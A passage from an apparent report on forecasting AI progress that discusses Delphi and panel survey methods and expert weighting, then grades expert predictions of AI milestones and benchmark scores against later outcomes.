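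When everyone moves halfway to the median, the gap halves and the group looks twice as certain, but the median doesn't change. It stays the same whenever people move towards it without crossing it. The published median can become more accurate only if some people cross it, most likely because of an argument or fact they hadn't considered. In the last row, the group has learned something even though the gap hasn't narrowed. A Delphi study that feeds back only statistics is therefore likely to increase agreement more than accuracy.

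Respondents can also drop out between rounds, as one in five did before the second round of NISTEP's 2019 survey. If those who leave mostly hold unusual views, the spread of answers narrows even though nobody has changed their mind.

Experiments still favour the Delphi method overall. In 16 accuracy comparisons with the plain average of people who never interacted, Delphi groups won 12, lost two and tied two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won five, lost one and tied one. But many of these experiments asked students questions whose answers the experimenters already knew, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of a research area ten years ahead.

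### A Delphi study of AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) applied the method to impact rather than maturity in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, they ran three rounds with 272 experts, who considered 24 kinds of AI risk, looking five years ahead. The experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, industry, government and civil society, according to IDM's news report on the study, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

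For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, under two scenarios. In one, organisations continue their existing practices, and in the other, they adopt pragmatic safety measures. The experts also rated which sectors and groups were most vulnerable and who was most responsible for acting, and gave written reasons for their ratings.

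The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if existing practices continue. With pragmatic safety measures, five risks remained above 10%. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks above or below 10%.

The panel agreed only weakly on priorities. IDM reports that when the experts named their top three concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. That is more agreement than chance would produce, since each of the 24 risks would have appeared on 12.5% of lists if everyone had picked three at random.

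Some of the agreement on probabilities may also be superficial. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy, so two panelists could both answer 20% while one imagined a financial crash and the other a pandemic. In Saeri and colleagues' description of the scale, "severe" losses stop at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start above $100 billion, so a panelist who expected a $50 billion loss had no obvious category for it.

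The written reasons helped the researchers find one such problem. They had asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but the scale had no category for harm to an AI. Several experts explained that their ratings reflected confusion about the question rather than a judgement about its importance, so the researchers left this risk out of their main chart. If they had collected only ratings, they might have mistaken the confusion for disagreement.

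Selection is a concern here too, because people who study AI risks are probably more likely to spend three rounds rating them. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and according to IDM, two of its employees sat on the panel. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence data collection or analysis, and two votes among 272 could hardly change the averages. They also published their data, so other researchers can look for the effects of feedback and dropout.

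### Asking the same people repeatedly

LEAP also surveys the same people repeatedly, but mainly to track how their views change as AI develops. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to survey it regularly until 2028. At launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so LEAP includes some of the staff whom ESPAI probably misses.

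A fixed panel can detect smaller changes of opinion than a fresh sample each year. The standard error of the change in the average is:

Standard error of change = s × √(2 × (1 − r) ÷ n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the answers, n is the number of respondents and r is the correlation between each person's answers in the two surveys. With 20 respondents and a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier example of a Radar topic, two independent samples (r = 0) give a standard error of 0.063. If the same 20 people answer twice and r is 0.8, it falls to 0.028. Asking the same people again doesn't make the panel more representative, though, and a panel that was too optimistic at the start will probably remain so.

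The Institute puts many of the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, which shows whether experts' expectations differ from those of people without a career in AI. For the software tasks that take eight hours, the public's median date was 2037, seven years after the experts'. But the groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026, which was eight months away. Their median forecasts for the length of task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by then were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

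Profession seems to matter less than one might expect. In LEAP's first three surveys, the Institute compared each pair of professions, out of four, on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 20. This is some evidence against the idea that industry staff are much more optimistic, but only a quarter of LEAP's industry members worked at the five leading companies. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

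Two well-designed surveys can still disagree. LEAP's median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey, which began a few months later, expected 10.1%. If profession makes little difference, the gap must have another cause, such as the wording, how the economists were selected, or the long scenarios they read before answering.

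### Weighting experts by accuracy

LEAP's organisers intend to track whose predictions prove most accurate, which would let analysts give those people's forecasts more weight. Reputation is a poor substitute for a track record. When researchers asked life scientists to predict their own and their colleagues' scores on test questions, the scientists largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings did not predict the actual scores well.

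The best-known method of weighting by performance is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for assessing technical risks. Experts answer about ten test questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which they believe the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These figures create four ranges, and for a well-calibrated expert, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall in them, from lowest to highest.

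The analyst measures how far the expert's results depart from those shares:

D = sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s ÷ p)

Here p is the expected share of true values in a range, and s is the actual share. A range with no true values adds nothing to D. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To find it, the analyst multiplies D by twice the number of test questions and looks up the result in a table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose two experts each answer ten questions.

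| Expert | Below low figure | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high figure | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The analyst then multiplies each expert's accuracy score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off. The overconfident expert may have the higher information score, but that is very unlikely to make up for an accuracy score more than 400 times lower. So in practice, one or two experts can determine most of the result because of how they answered about ten questions.

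Testing performance weights on the same questions used to set them can overstate their benefits. In 2008, Robert Clemen tested them on other questions and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Colson and Cooke (2017) later ran a larger check on 33 studies, in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 on a combined measure of accuracy and information. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were better calibrated on the held-back questions. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false certainty might therefore still prefer equal weights.

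Good test questions are especially hard to write for an AI research area. Their answers must be known within months, but the forecast may concern an advance ten years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about task length at the end of 2026 would be answered soon enough, but a person who follows benchmarks closely could answer it well without knowing when robots will learn to work in unfamiliar homes. Information also changes while a survey is open. The Institute began that survey on 20 April 2026, and on 8 May METR, the research organisation that maintains the task-length benchmark, added results for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone who answered after that had an advantage unrelated to judgement.

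### Convergence or disagreement

Dannemand Andersen and colleagues describe the Delphi method as aiming for consensus, whereas GESDA wants the Radar's workshops to preserve disagreement. Which is better depends on why the experts disagree. If two researchers have understood "major advance" differently, exchanging reasons can clear up the apparent disagreement. But if one thinks language models can learn how the physical world works and the other thinks this needs a new approach, pressure to converge would hide a disagreement that a funder needs to know about, since it might be wise to fund both approaches. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theoretical models or values, and that structured disagreement is more useful to them than consensus.

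The workshops may bring out less disagreement than GESDA intends because participants speak in front of each other. A junior researcher who thinks the lead discussant's dates are far too early may keep quiet. GESDA could borrow the anonymity of a Delphi study without its aim of consensus. It could ask participants privately for their dates and reasons before the workshop, then publish the full range alongside the brief.

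## Did AI milestones arrive when surveyed researchers expected?

ESPAI is the best source for checking experts' forecasts against what happened, because since 2016 it has asked researchers when AI will be able to do dozens of specific tasks. By October 2026, the median predicted dates for 21 of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey had passed. Many milestones involving text, code or games arrived on time or early, while several involving robots arrived late. The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics, where respondents expected AI to take decades to produce results that it appears to have produced already.

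### Why the grades are uncertain

In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". A public demonstration is thus proof that a task is feasible, but a task could also be feasible without one, since perhaps no well-resourced laboratory cared enough to try. Judgments that a milestone arrived late are therefore less certain than judgments that one arrived early.

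Many of the tasks also compare machines with people without specifying which people or how many trials. A system that transcribes speech better than a typical person in a quiet room but worse in a crowded bar could be judged to have either passed or failed.

A median date is when respondents thought the chance of arrival reached 50%, so the timing of one task, even when clear, is weak evidence of whether its forecast was good. If 21 independent tasks each had an even chance of arriving by their median dates, we would expect about 10 or 11 to do so, and any number from 6 to 15 would be unremarkable. But the tasks aren't independent, because large language models made many of the text tasks feasible at about the same time. Counting each one as a separate success or failure therefore exaggerates the evidence.

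Researchers' later answers also don't show whether the milestones arrived when expected. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, and 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. This may mean that researchers came to think the 2016 dates were too early, but for some tasks the date could only move later. The 2016 respondents had expected AI to master Angry Birds, poker, laundry folding and the strategy game StarCraft II before October 2023, and anyone answering in that month had to give a future date. Grace and colleagues kept old tasks in the survey even if they thought AI had already achieved them. In the fixed-years version, a respondent who also thought so could only say that the task was certain to be feasible within ten years.

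### Games and language

The poker milestone arrived close to its forecast date. The 2016 respondents expected AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker by early 2020. In July 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported that their program Pluribus had beaten elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. A tournament has more players and changing stakes, but few people would say the forecast was wrong.

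StarCraft is harder to grade. The task was to beat the best players at least half the time, using only video of the screen. In October 2019, nearly three years before the median date, DeepMind reported that its AlphaStar system ranked above 99.8% of active players. But AlphaStar was not clearly better than the very best, and it received information about the game in a more convenient form than video. Atari was a clearer success, as DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard test set in 2020, about five years early.

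Respondents thought Angry Birds would be the easiest game and expected AI to beat the best human players on new levels by mid-2019. That forecast seems to have been too early. In 2023 Cheng Xue and colleagues found that AI agents, including entrants from the annual Angry Birds competition, still did far worse than people on physical puzzles built in the game. University teams wrote most of those agents, so a company with DeepMind's budget might have succeeded sooner.

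For translation, the milestone in the 2016 survey was to match a person who speaks both languages but has no training as a translator. Respondents expected AI to reach it by 2024 for most types of text and most popular languages. In 2020, Martin Popel and colleagues reported that their system preserved meaning better than professional translators when translating English news into Czech, although readers found the professionals' translations more fluent. News is only one type of text, but given how much translation systems have improved since, the forecast was probably right or slightly too late.

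Surveyed researchers expected AI to write the history essay by early 2026. In a 2023 study by Steffen Herbold and colleagues, teachers gave ChatGPT's argumentative essays higher marks than those by secondary-school students. The survey also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016 these checked for copied text, but many schools now also use software that checks for AI writing, so it is debatable whether AI has met this requirement.

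Simple programming also arrived earlier than forecast. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex could write short Python functions from descriptions, three years before the median forecast for coding algorithms such as quicksort. However, the forecast task allowed the system only a specification and some examples, and Codex had probably seen quicksort many times in its training data.

### Robots, driving and whole jobs

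Robotics milestones were more clearly late. Respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee by early 2022. In October 2022, Yahav Avigal and colleagues presented a robot that folded 30 to 40 garments an hour. This was several times faster than earlier systems but still slower than a practised shop assistant, who folds a shirt in well under a minute.

Surveyed researchers expected a robot that could assemble any LEGO set by late 2024. In 2025 Philip Huang and colleagues presented a pair of robot arms that built custom LEGO designs, and they believed it was the first system to do so with ordinary bricks. However, it used a tool made for handling bricks, whereas the survey ruled out specialised hardware, and it was far from able to build every LEGO set.

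It is hard to judge whether AI can match humans at jobs that consist of many small tasks, such as telephone banking. Respondents expected AI to match human telephone banking operators by mid-2024, including on unusual requests. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. This suggests that the milestone came later than expected but doesn't prove it, because one bank's adoption of AI doesn't show what the best laboratory could have built.

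Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to be able to drive trucks by 2027. In May 2025 the American company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Driving one motorway route is also much less than doing everything a truck driver does. Respondents to the 2023 survey were less optimistic than those in 2016. Grace and colleagues' chart lists milestones in order of date, and truck driving falls between two tasks that their preprint puts 12 years away. That implies a date around 2035, eight years later than the 2016 forecast.

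Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected change even sooner. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 survey, gives their forecasts as 10.2 years for truck driving and 10 years for retail sales, so both dates passed in 2026. Those who had studied in North America put retail sales 20.2 years away. To replace a shop assistant, a machine would have to find, handle and restock goods as well as answer questions, so the North American date looks more plausible for now.

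The next table lists selected tasks from the 2016 survey, with some of the wording shortened. The dates count forward from mid-2016, when researchers answered, except for the three occupations and the bestseller, which use the report's rounded years.

| Task in the 2016 survey | Median date | What has happened | Source for the outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | Mid-2019 | Agents still far below people in 2023 | Xue and colleagues | Late; disputed, because few well-funded teams tried |
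| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | Early 2020 | Program beat elite professionals in 2019 | Brown and Sandholm | On time; fairly clear |
| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | Early 2022 | 30 to 40 garments an hour in late 2022 | Avigal and colleagues | Late; clear |
| "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time, from video | Mid-2022 | Above 99.8% of players in 2019, but not from video | DeepMind | Disputed |
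| Translate "about as good as a human who is fluent in both languages but unskilled" | Mid-2024 | Rivalled professionals on Czech news by 2020 | Popel and colleagues | On time or early; disputed for other texts |
| "Provide phone banking services as well as human operators can" | Mid-2024 | Bank reversed job cuts in 2025 | Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Disputed |
| "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort" | Mid-2024 | Short functions from descriptions in 2021 | OpenAI | Early; fairly clear |
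| "Physically assemble any LEGO set", with ordinary robotics hardware | Late 2024 | Custom designs in 2025, with a special tool | Huang and colleagues | Late; fairly clear |
| "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge" | Early 2025 | Beat the benchmark on all 57 test games in 2020 | DeepMind | Early; clear |
| "Write an essay for a high-school history class that would receive high grades" | Early 2026 | Teachers preferred ChatGPT's essays in 2023 | Herbold and colleagues | Early; disputed on plagiarism detectors |
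| Truck driver (whole occupation) | 2027 | Driverless freight on one route in 2025 | Aurora | Not due |
| Retail salesperson (whole occupation) | 2031 | Later surveys gave later dates | Grace and colleagues | Not due |
| Write fiction "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 2049 | Respondents in 2023 expected it by 2033 | Grace and colleagues | Not due |
| Surgeon (whole occupation) | 2053 | Later surveys gave later dates | Grace and colleagues | Not due |

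The bestseller milestone will be hard to judge even if it comes early. Books often sell because of the author's name or the publisher's marketing, and a publisher might not disclose that a machine wrote one.

### How others have graded the surveys

In March 2023 Patrick Levermore graded the forecasts for the 2016 tasks on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. For each task, he worked out what probability the researchers had given to its arrival by early 2023 and decided whether anyone had publicly achieved it. He then used these probabilities and outcomes to calculate a Brier score, rather than treating each median as a deadline. The survey scored 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

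Levermore also tested whether the researchers' dates were consistently too early or too late. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had put every task 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 if they had put every task 1.5 times nearer. By his count, AI could do ten of the tasks, when the survey implied about nine. The dates therefore showed no strong overall bias up to that point, though this result depends on one person's judgments and on publicly known systems.

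Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches a different conclusion. He compares several groups' forecasts with events over the previous 18 months and finds that most underestimated the pace of progress. For his own formal forecasts, he checks whether the outcome fell within the range he had given, which is fairer than checking only a median. However, he concentrates on benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue, where progress has been fast, and doesn't grade forecasts about laundry or LEGO. His assessment is more recent than Levermore's, so the two are compatible if software progress sped up in between while robotics remained behind.

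Adamczewski recommends that surveys report the years by which experts give an event a 20% and an 80% chance of happening, instead of the median alone. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 60% of a large set of independent tasks should be achieved between the two dates, 20% before them, and 20% after them or never. Comparing these shares with the actual results would show overconfidence as well as bias, but graders would have to wait for the later dates before giving a final score.

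Outside studies are of limited use for checking the surveys. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that a 2019 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, so much of the follow-up's data doesn't show whether opinion had changed.

### The milestones due by 2028

The 2023 survey added tasks for AI systems that work without supervision. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment site, fine-tune a language model (adjust it with further training) and imitate a popular musician. AI seems to have reached all three milestones early, though this is reasonably clear only for fine-tuning.

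In late 2025 the PostTrainBench project gave coding agents ten hours and one graphics processor to improve small open models. The agents raised the models' scores on set benchmarks, which almost exactly matches the milestone described in the survey. Their gains were much smaller than those the models' own developers had achieved, but the milestone required only an improvement.

The payment site milestone is hard to judge because the site must be secure. According to Todd, by April 2026 AI systems could complete software tasks that take a person three hours about 80% of the time, which is probably enough for a simple shop that uses an existing payment service. But in 2025 the security company Veracode found flaws in 45% of the AI-written code samples it tested. A site that leaked card numbers would fail the test, and a demonstration would not reveal the leak.

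In a 2025 survey for the streaming service Deezer, 97% of listeners could not reliably tell AI-generated songs from human ones. But the music milestone concerns a song by a particular artist, judged by experienced listeners who would know that artist's voice and habits much better than the listeners surveyed.

The surveyed researchers expected AI to find and patch a security flaw later, by about 2033. Autonomous systems found and patched flaws in widely used open-source software in August 2025, at the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The organisers had planted most of these flaws, but the systems also found 18 real ones.

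| Task in the 2023 or 2024 survey | Median date | What has happened | Source for the outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "build a website from scratch that can handle payment processing", without more human input | 2028 or sooner | AI reliably completes three-hour software tasks, but its code often has security flaws | Todd; Veracode | Probably early; disputed on security |
| "download and finetune an existing open source LLM", improving a benchmark score | 2028 or sooner | Agents did this in 2025 | PostTrainBench | Early; fairly clear |
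| "Produce a song that is indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist" | 2028 or sooner | Most listeners can't identify AI songs | Deezer | Disputed |
| "find and patch a security flaw" in open-source software that more than 100,000 people use | About 2033 | Autonomous systems did this in 2025 | DARPA | Early; fairly clear |
| Choose from long-standing unsolved mathematics problems and "solve one without more input from humans" | About 2050 (2023), 2054 (2024) | OpenAI claimed a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 | Todd | Probably early; disputed |

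### The mathematics problem

AI had already progressed faster in mathematics than researchers expected before it solved the unsolved problems. In 2016 researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human entrant scored 90.

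This was about 25 years earlier than the median forecast, but that alone doesn't prove the 2016 forecast was poor. If the chance of success is the same each year, a task with a median of 33.8 years has about an 18% chance of being achieved within 9.5 years.

The forecast for the unsolved problem was further off. According to Todd, the median date given in December 2024 was about 2054, some 29 years ahead. Assuming again a constant yearly chance of success, that implies only about a 4% chance by September 2026. The true figure could be higher, since many respondents' curves don't have a constant yearly chance, but few respondents can have expected a solution within two years.

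On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. According to Todd, nobody had formally validated the result by late October, and doing so could take several years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, requires the proof to be published and then accepted by mathematicians over at least two years. A forecast that resolved only when the institute awarded the prize could not come true before 2028.

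In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) counts the solution of Millennium Problems among prophecies that have come true, and criticises people who raise their standard each time AI meets it. He is right that graders should keep to a forecast's original wording. But he is a computer scientist responding to the announcement, and his post does not check the proof.

Solving any one problem on the survey's list would be enough, even if Navier–Stokes remained unsolved. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, called it perhaps the best-known problem in discrete geometry. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher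 dimensions. The conjecture says that certain polynomial maps can always be reversed. A counterexample is much easier to check than a long proof, because a checker only needs to confirm that the map is of the right type and sends two different points to the same place.

In October, according to The Next Web, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by then, but the Economist article he links to describes this as OpenAI's claim. It is therefore still unclear how many results outside mathematicians have verified, though only one candidate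 needs to be correct to satisfy the milestone's correctness requirement.

Whether the proof met the requirement for no further human input may be harder to settle. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. According to The Straits Times, Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying an unusual approach that the pair had spent months developing, and OpenAI denied having had any access to their work. If the approach came from people, a valid proof might still fail the survey's test. No one can rule this out unless OpenAI publishes what its agents received.

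The 2023 respondents also seem to have got the order of advances wrong. They expected a robot to be able to wire a new house in about 2040, ten years before they expected AI to solve a famous mathematics problem.

But AI can solve famous problems without taking over mathematical research. Respondents in 2023 put another task in the survey, routinely choosing and proving publishable theorems, 22 years away. The famous results don't meet that standard, because people posed the problems. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners wrote that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for gaining insight. On their view, the forecast for solving a problem was about a visible achievement, which is easier to recognise than progress in the area as a whole.

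### The share of human tasks

Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee tried to measure progress across the whole economy in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a survey they carried out at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that AI could feasibly automate 21.5% of human tasks at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year date passed in 2023, but nobody can say whether the forecast was right.

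The survey defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, but didn't list them. Without a list, a grader can't decide whether "answering customer emails" is one task or twenty. Each unique task presumably counts once, however many people do it, so AI could do 40% of tasks even if those tasks make up only a small share of working hours.

A later study shows how much the answer depends on the definition. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could make about 15% of American workers' tasks significantly faster without lowering quality. With extra software built around the model, the figure rose to between 47% and 56%. The 40% forecast lies between these estimates, but speeding up a task isn't the same as automating it, so we can't use either figure to judge whether the forecast was right.

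The respondents also disagreed about what share of tasks AI could already do. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that the answers had minimal value as quantitative forecasts. Someone who thought in 2018 that AI could already do 50% of tasks and someone who thought it could do 5% probably differed in what they counted as a task rather than in what they knew about AI.

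Even the survey's answers are slightly inconsistent with each other. If the share of tasks AI could do rose steadily from 40% after five years to 60% after ten, it would pass 50% after seven and a half. But the median answer was ten years when the researchers asked directly how long it would take for AI to have an even chance of being able to do half of all human tasks.

The organisers could have made the forecast scorable by drawing a random sample from a fixed list of tasks in 2018 and having people test AI systems on the same sample in 2023. The typical sampling error would be:

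Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of tasks that AI can do and n is the number of tasks tested. Testing 400 tasks would be expensive, and many would need a robot, but if p were 40%, the standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 40% from 30%.

The same survey did include four questions about specific events, partly to assess how good the respondents were at forecasting. For two of them, respondents gave the probability that level 4 self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2019 and the probability that level 5 cars would be available by the end of 2021. A level 4 car drives itself within a limited area or set of conditions, and a level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a person could drive. No level 5 car was available by the end of 2021. Whether level 4 cars were available by the end of 2019 is debatable, because Waymo was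 carrying some passengers without a driver near Phoenix that year but didn't open the service to the general public until October 2020.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues published their results before all of these events could resolve, and didn't report respondents' probabilities, except that 41 of the 157 experts answered 0% or 100% to at least one of the four questions. Anyone with the original answers could now calculate Brier scores for the level 5 question and check whether the researchers who were too optimistic about cars also expected everything else to be automated fastest.

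## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress since 2021?

Many forecasts made since 2021 predict what score AI will reach by a given date on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, so they are easier to check than forecasts of the older milestones. These forecasts have mostly been too low. Forecasts of how people use AI and what they think of it have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

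### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Forecasters' first large miss was on MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares results with forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 from people competing for prizes on the platform Hypermind. The best model at the time solved about 7% of the problems, and the forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. In June 2022 a Google model solved 50.3%, almost reaching the 2025 forecast three years early.

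The forecasters had some reason for caution, because the researchers who released MATH had found that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and thought that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. However, progress was slower than the forecasters expected on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model. Steinhardt later made his own predictions and judged those due in June 2023 to be well calibrated, though they covered too few benchmarks to show much.

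In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered forecasting questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. These include questions about MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages.

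| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the olympiad, the Brier scores are (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 for the experts. The experts thought gold almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups scored close to 1, the worst possible score.

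The experts' optimism made them less accurate on green technology, whereas on AI the more optimistic forecasters were closer to the actual outcomes. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Different experts answered the AI and climate questions, so the optimism wasn't limited to one group. This fits Tichy's finding that specialists are optimistic about their own fields.

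Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly, or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

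### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the following year, and 421 people answered. They were not typical, in that half expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the researchers in the 2023 ESPAI survey gave it an even chance by 2047. About a third of the AI Digest respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the respondents' forecasts with the outcomes.

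| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
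| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecasts for the benchmarks were fairly accurate. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of respondents' ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly the share implied by their stated confidence. This is only mild evidence of calibration, because each benchmark's figure depends on a single outcome.

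The median FrontierMath forecast was so accurate partly because two errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Epoch AI thinks the later group put slightly too much weight on o3. The 24% score came from OpenAI's own test, and Epoch's highest score for the model was 18.7%.

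Respondents whose Cybench forecasts were too low often argued that companies would avoid publishing high scores, since these might suggest that their models were dangerous. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents thought the score would approach its ceiling because companies liked to advertise their results and would work hard to improve them. The median forecast of 88% was very ambitious. The many models that Epoch had run had together solved 87% of the problems, and a single model would have had to do slightly better than that. The OSWorld result is harder to interpret because the benchmark's organisers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

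Forecasts of risk were less accurate. Respondents estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic scientific training.

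### The LEAP panel's benchmark forecasts

In mid-2025 LEAP's panelists also forecast scores on FrontierMath's first three tiers, whose problems range from advanced undergraduate to research level. The medians below come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and the last column comes from Epoch AI and Todd.

| Date | Expert median | Score that the median expert gave a 25% chance of exceeding | Public median | Best score |
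|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 41.3% | 27% | 40.7% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 70.0% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 93.0% | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |

The 2025 result was above the experts' median forecast but within the range they considered quite likely. The September 2026 score was a much bigger surprise, because AI had passed a level that the median expert thought it would probably not reach even by 2030. Part of the increase may come from changes to the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after it are not strictly comparable.

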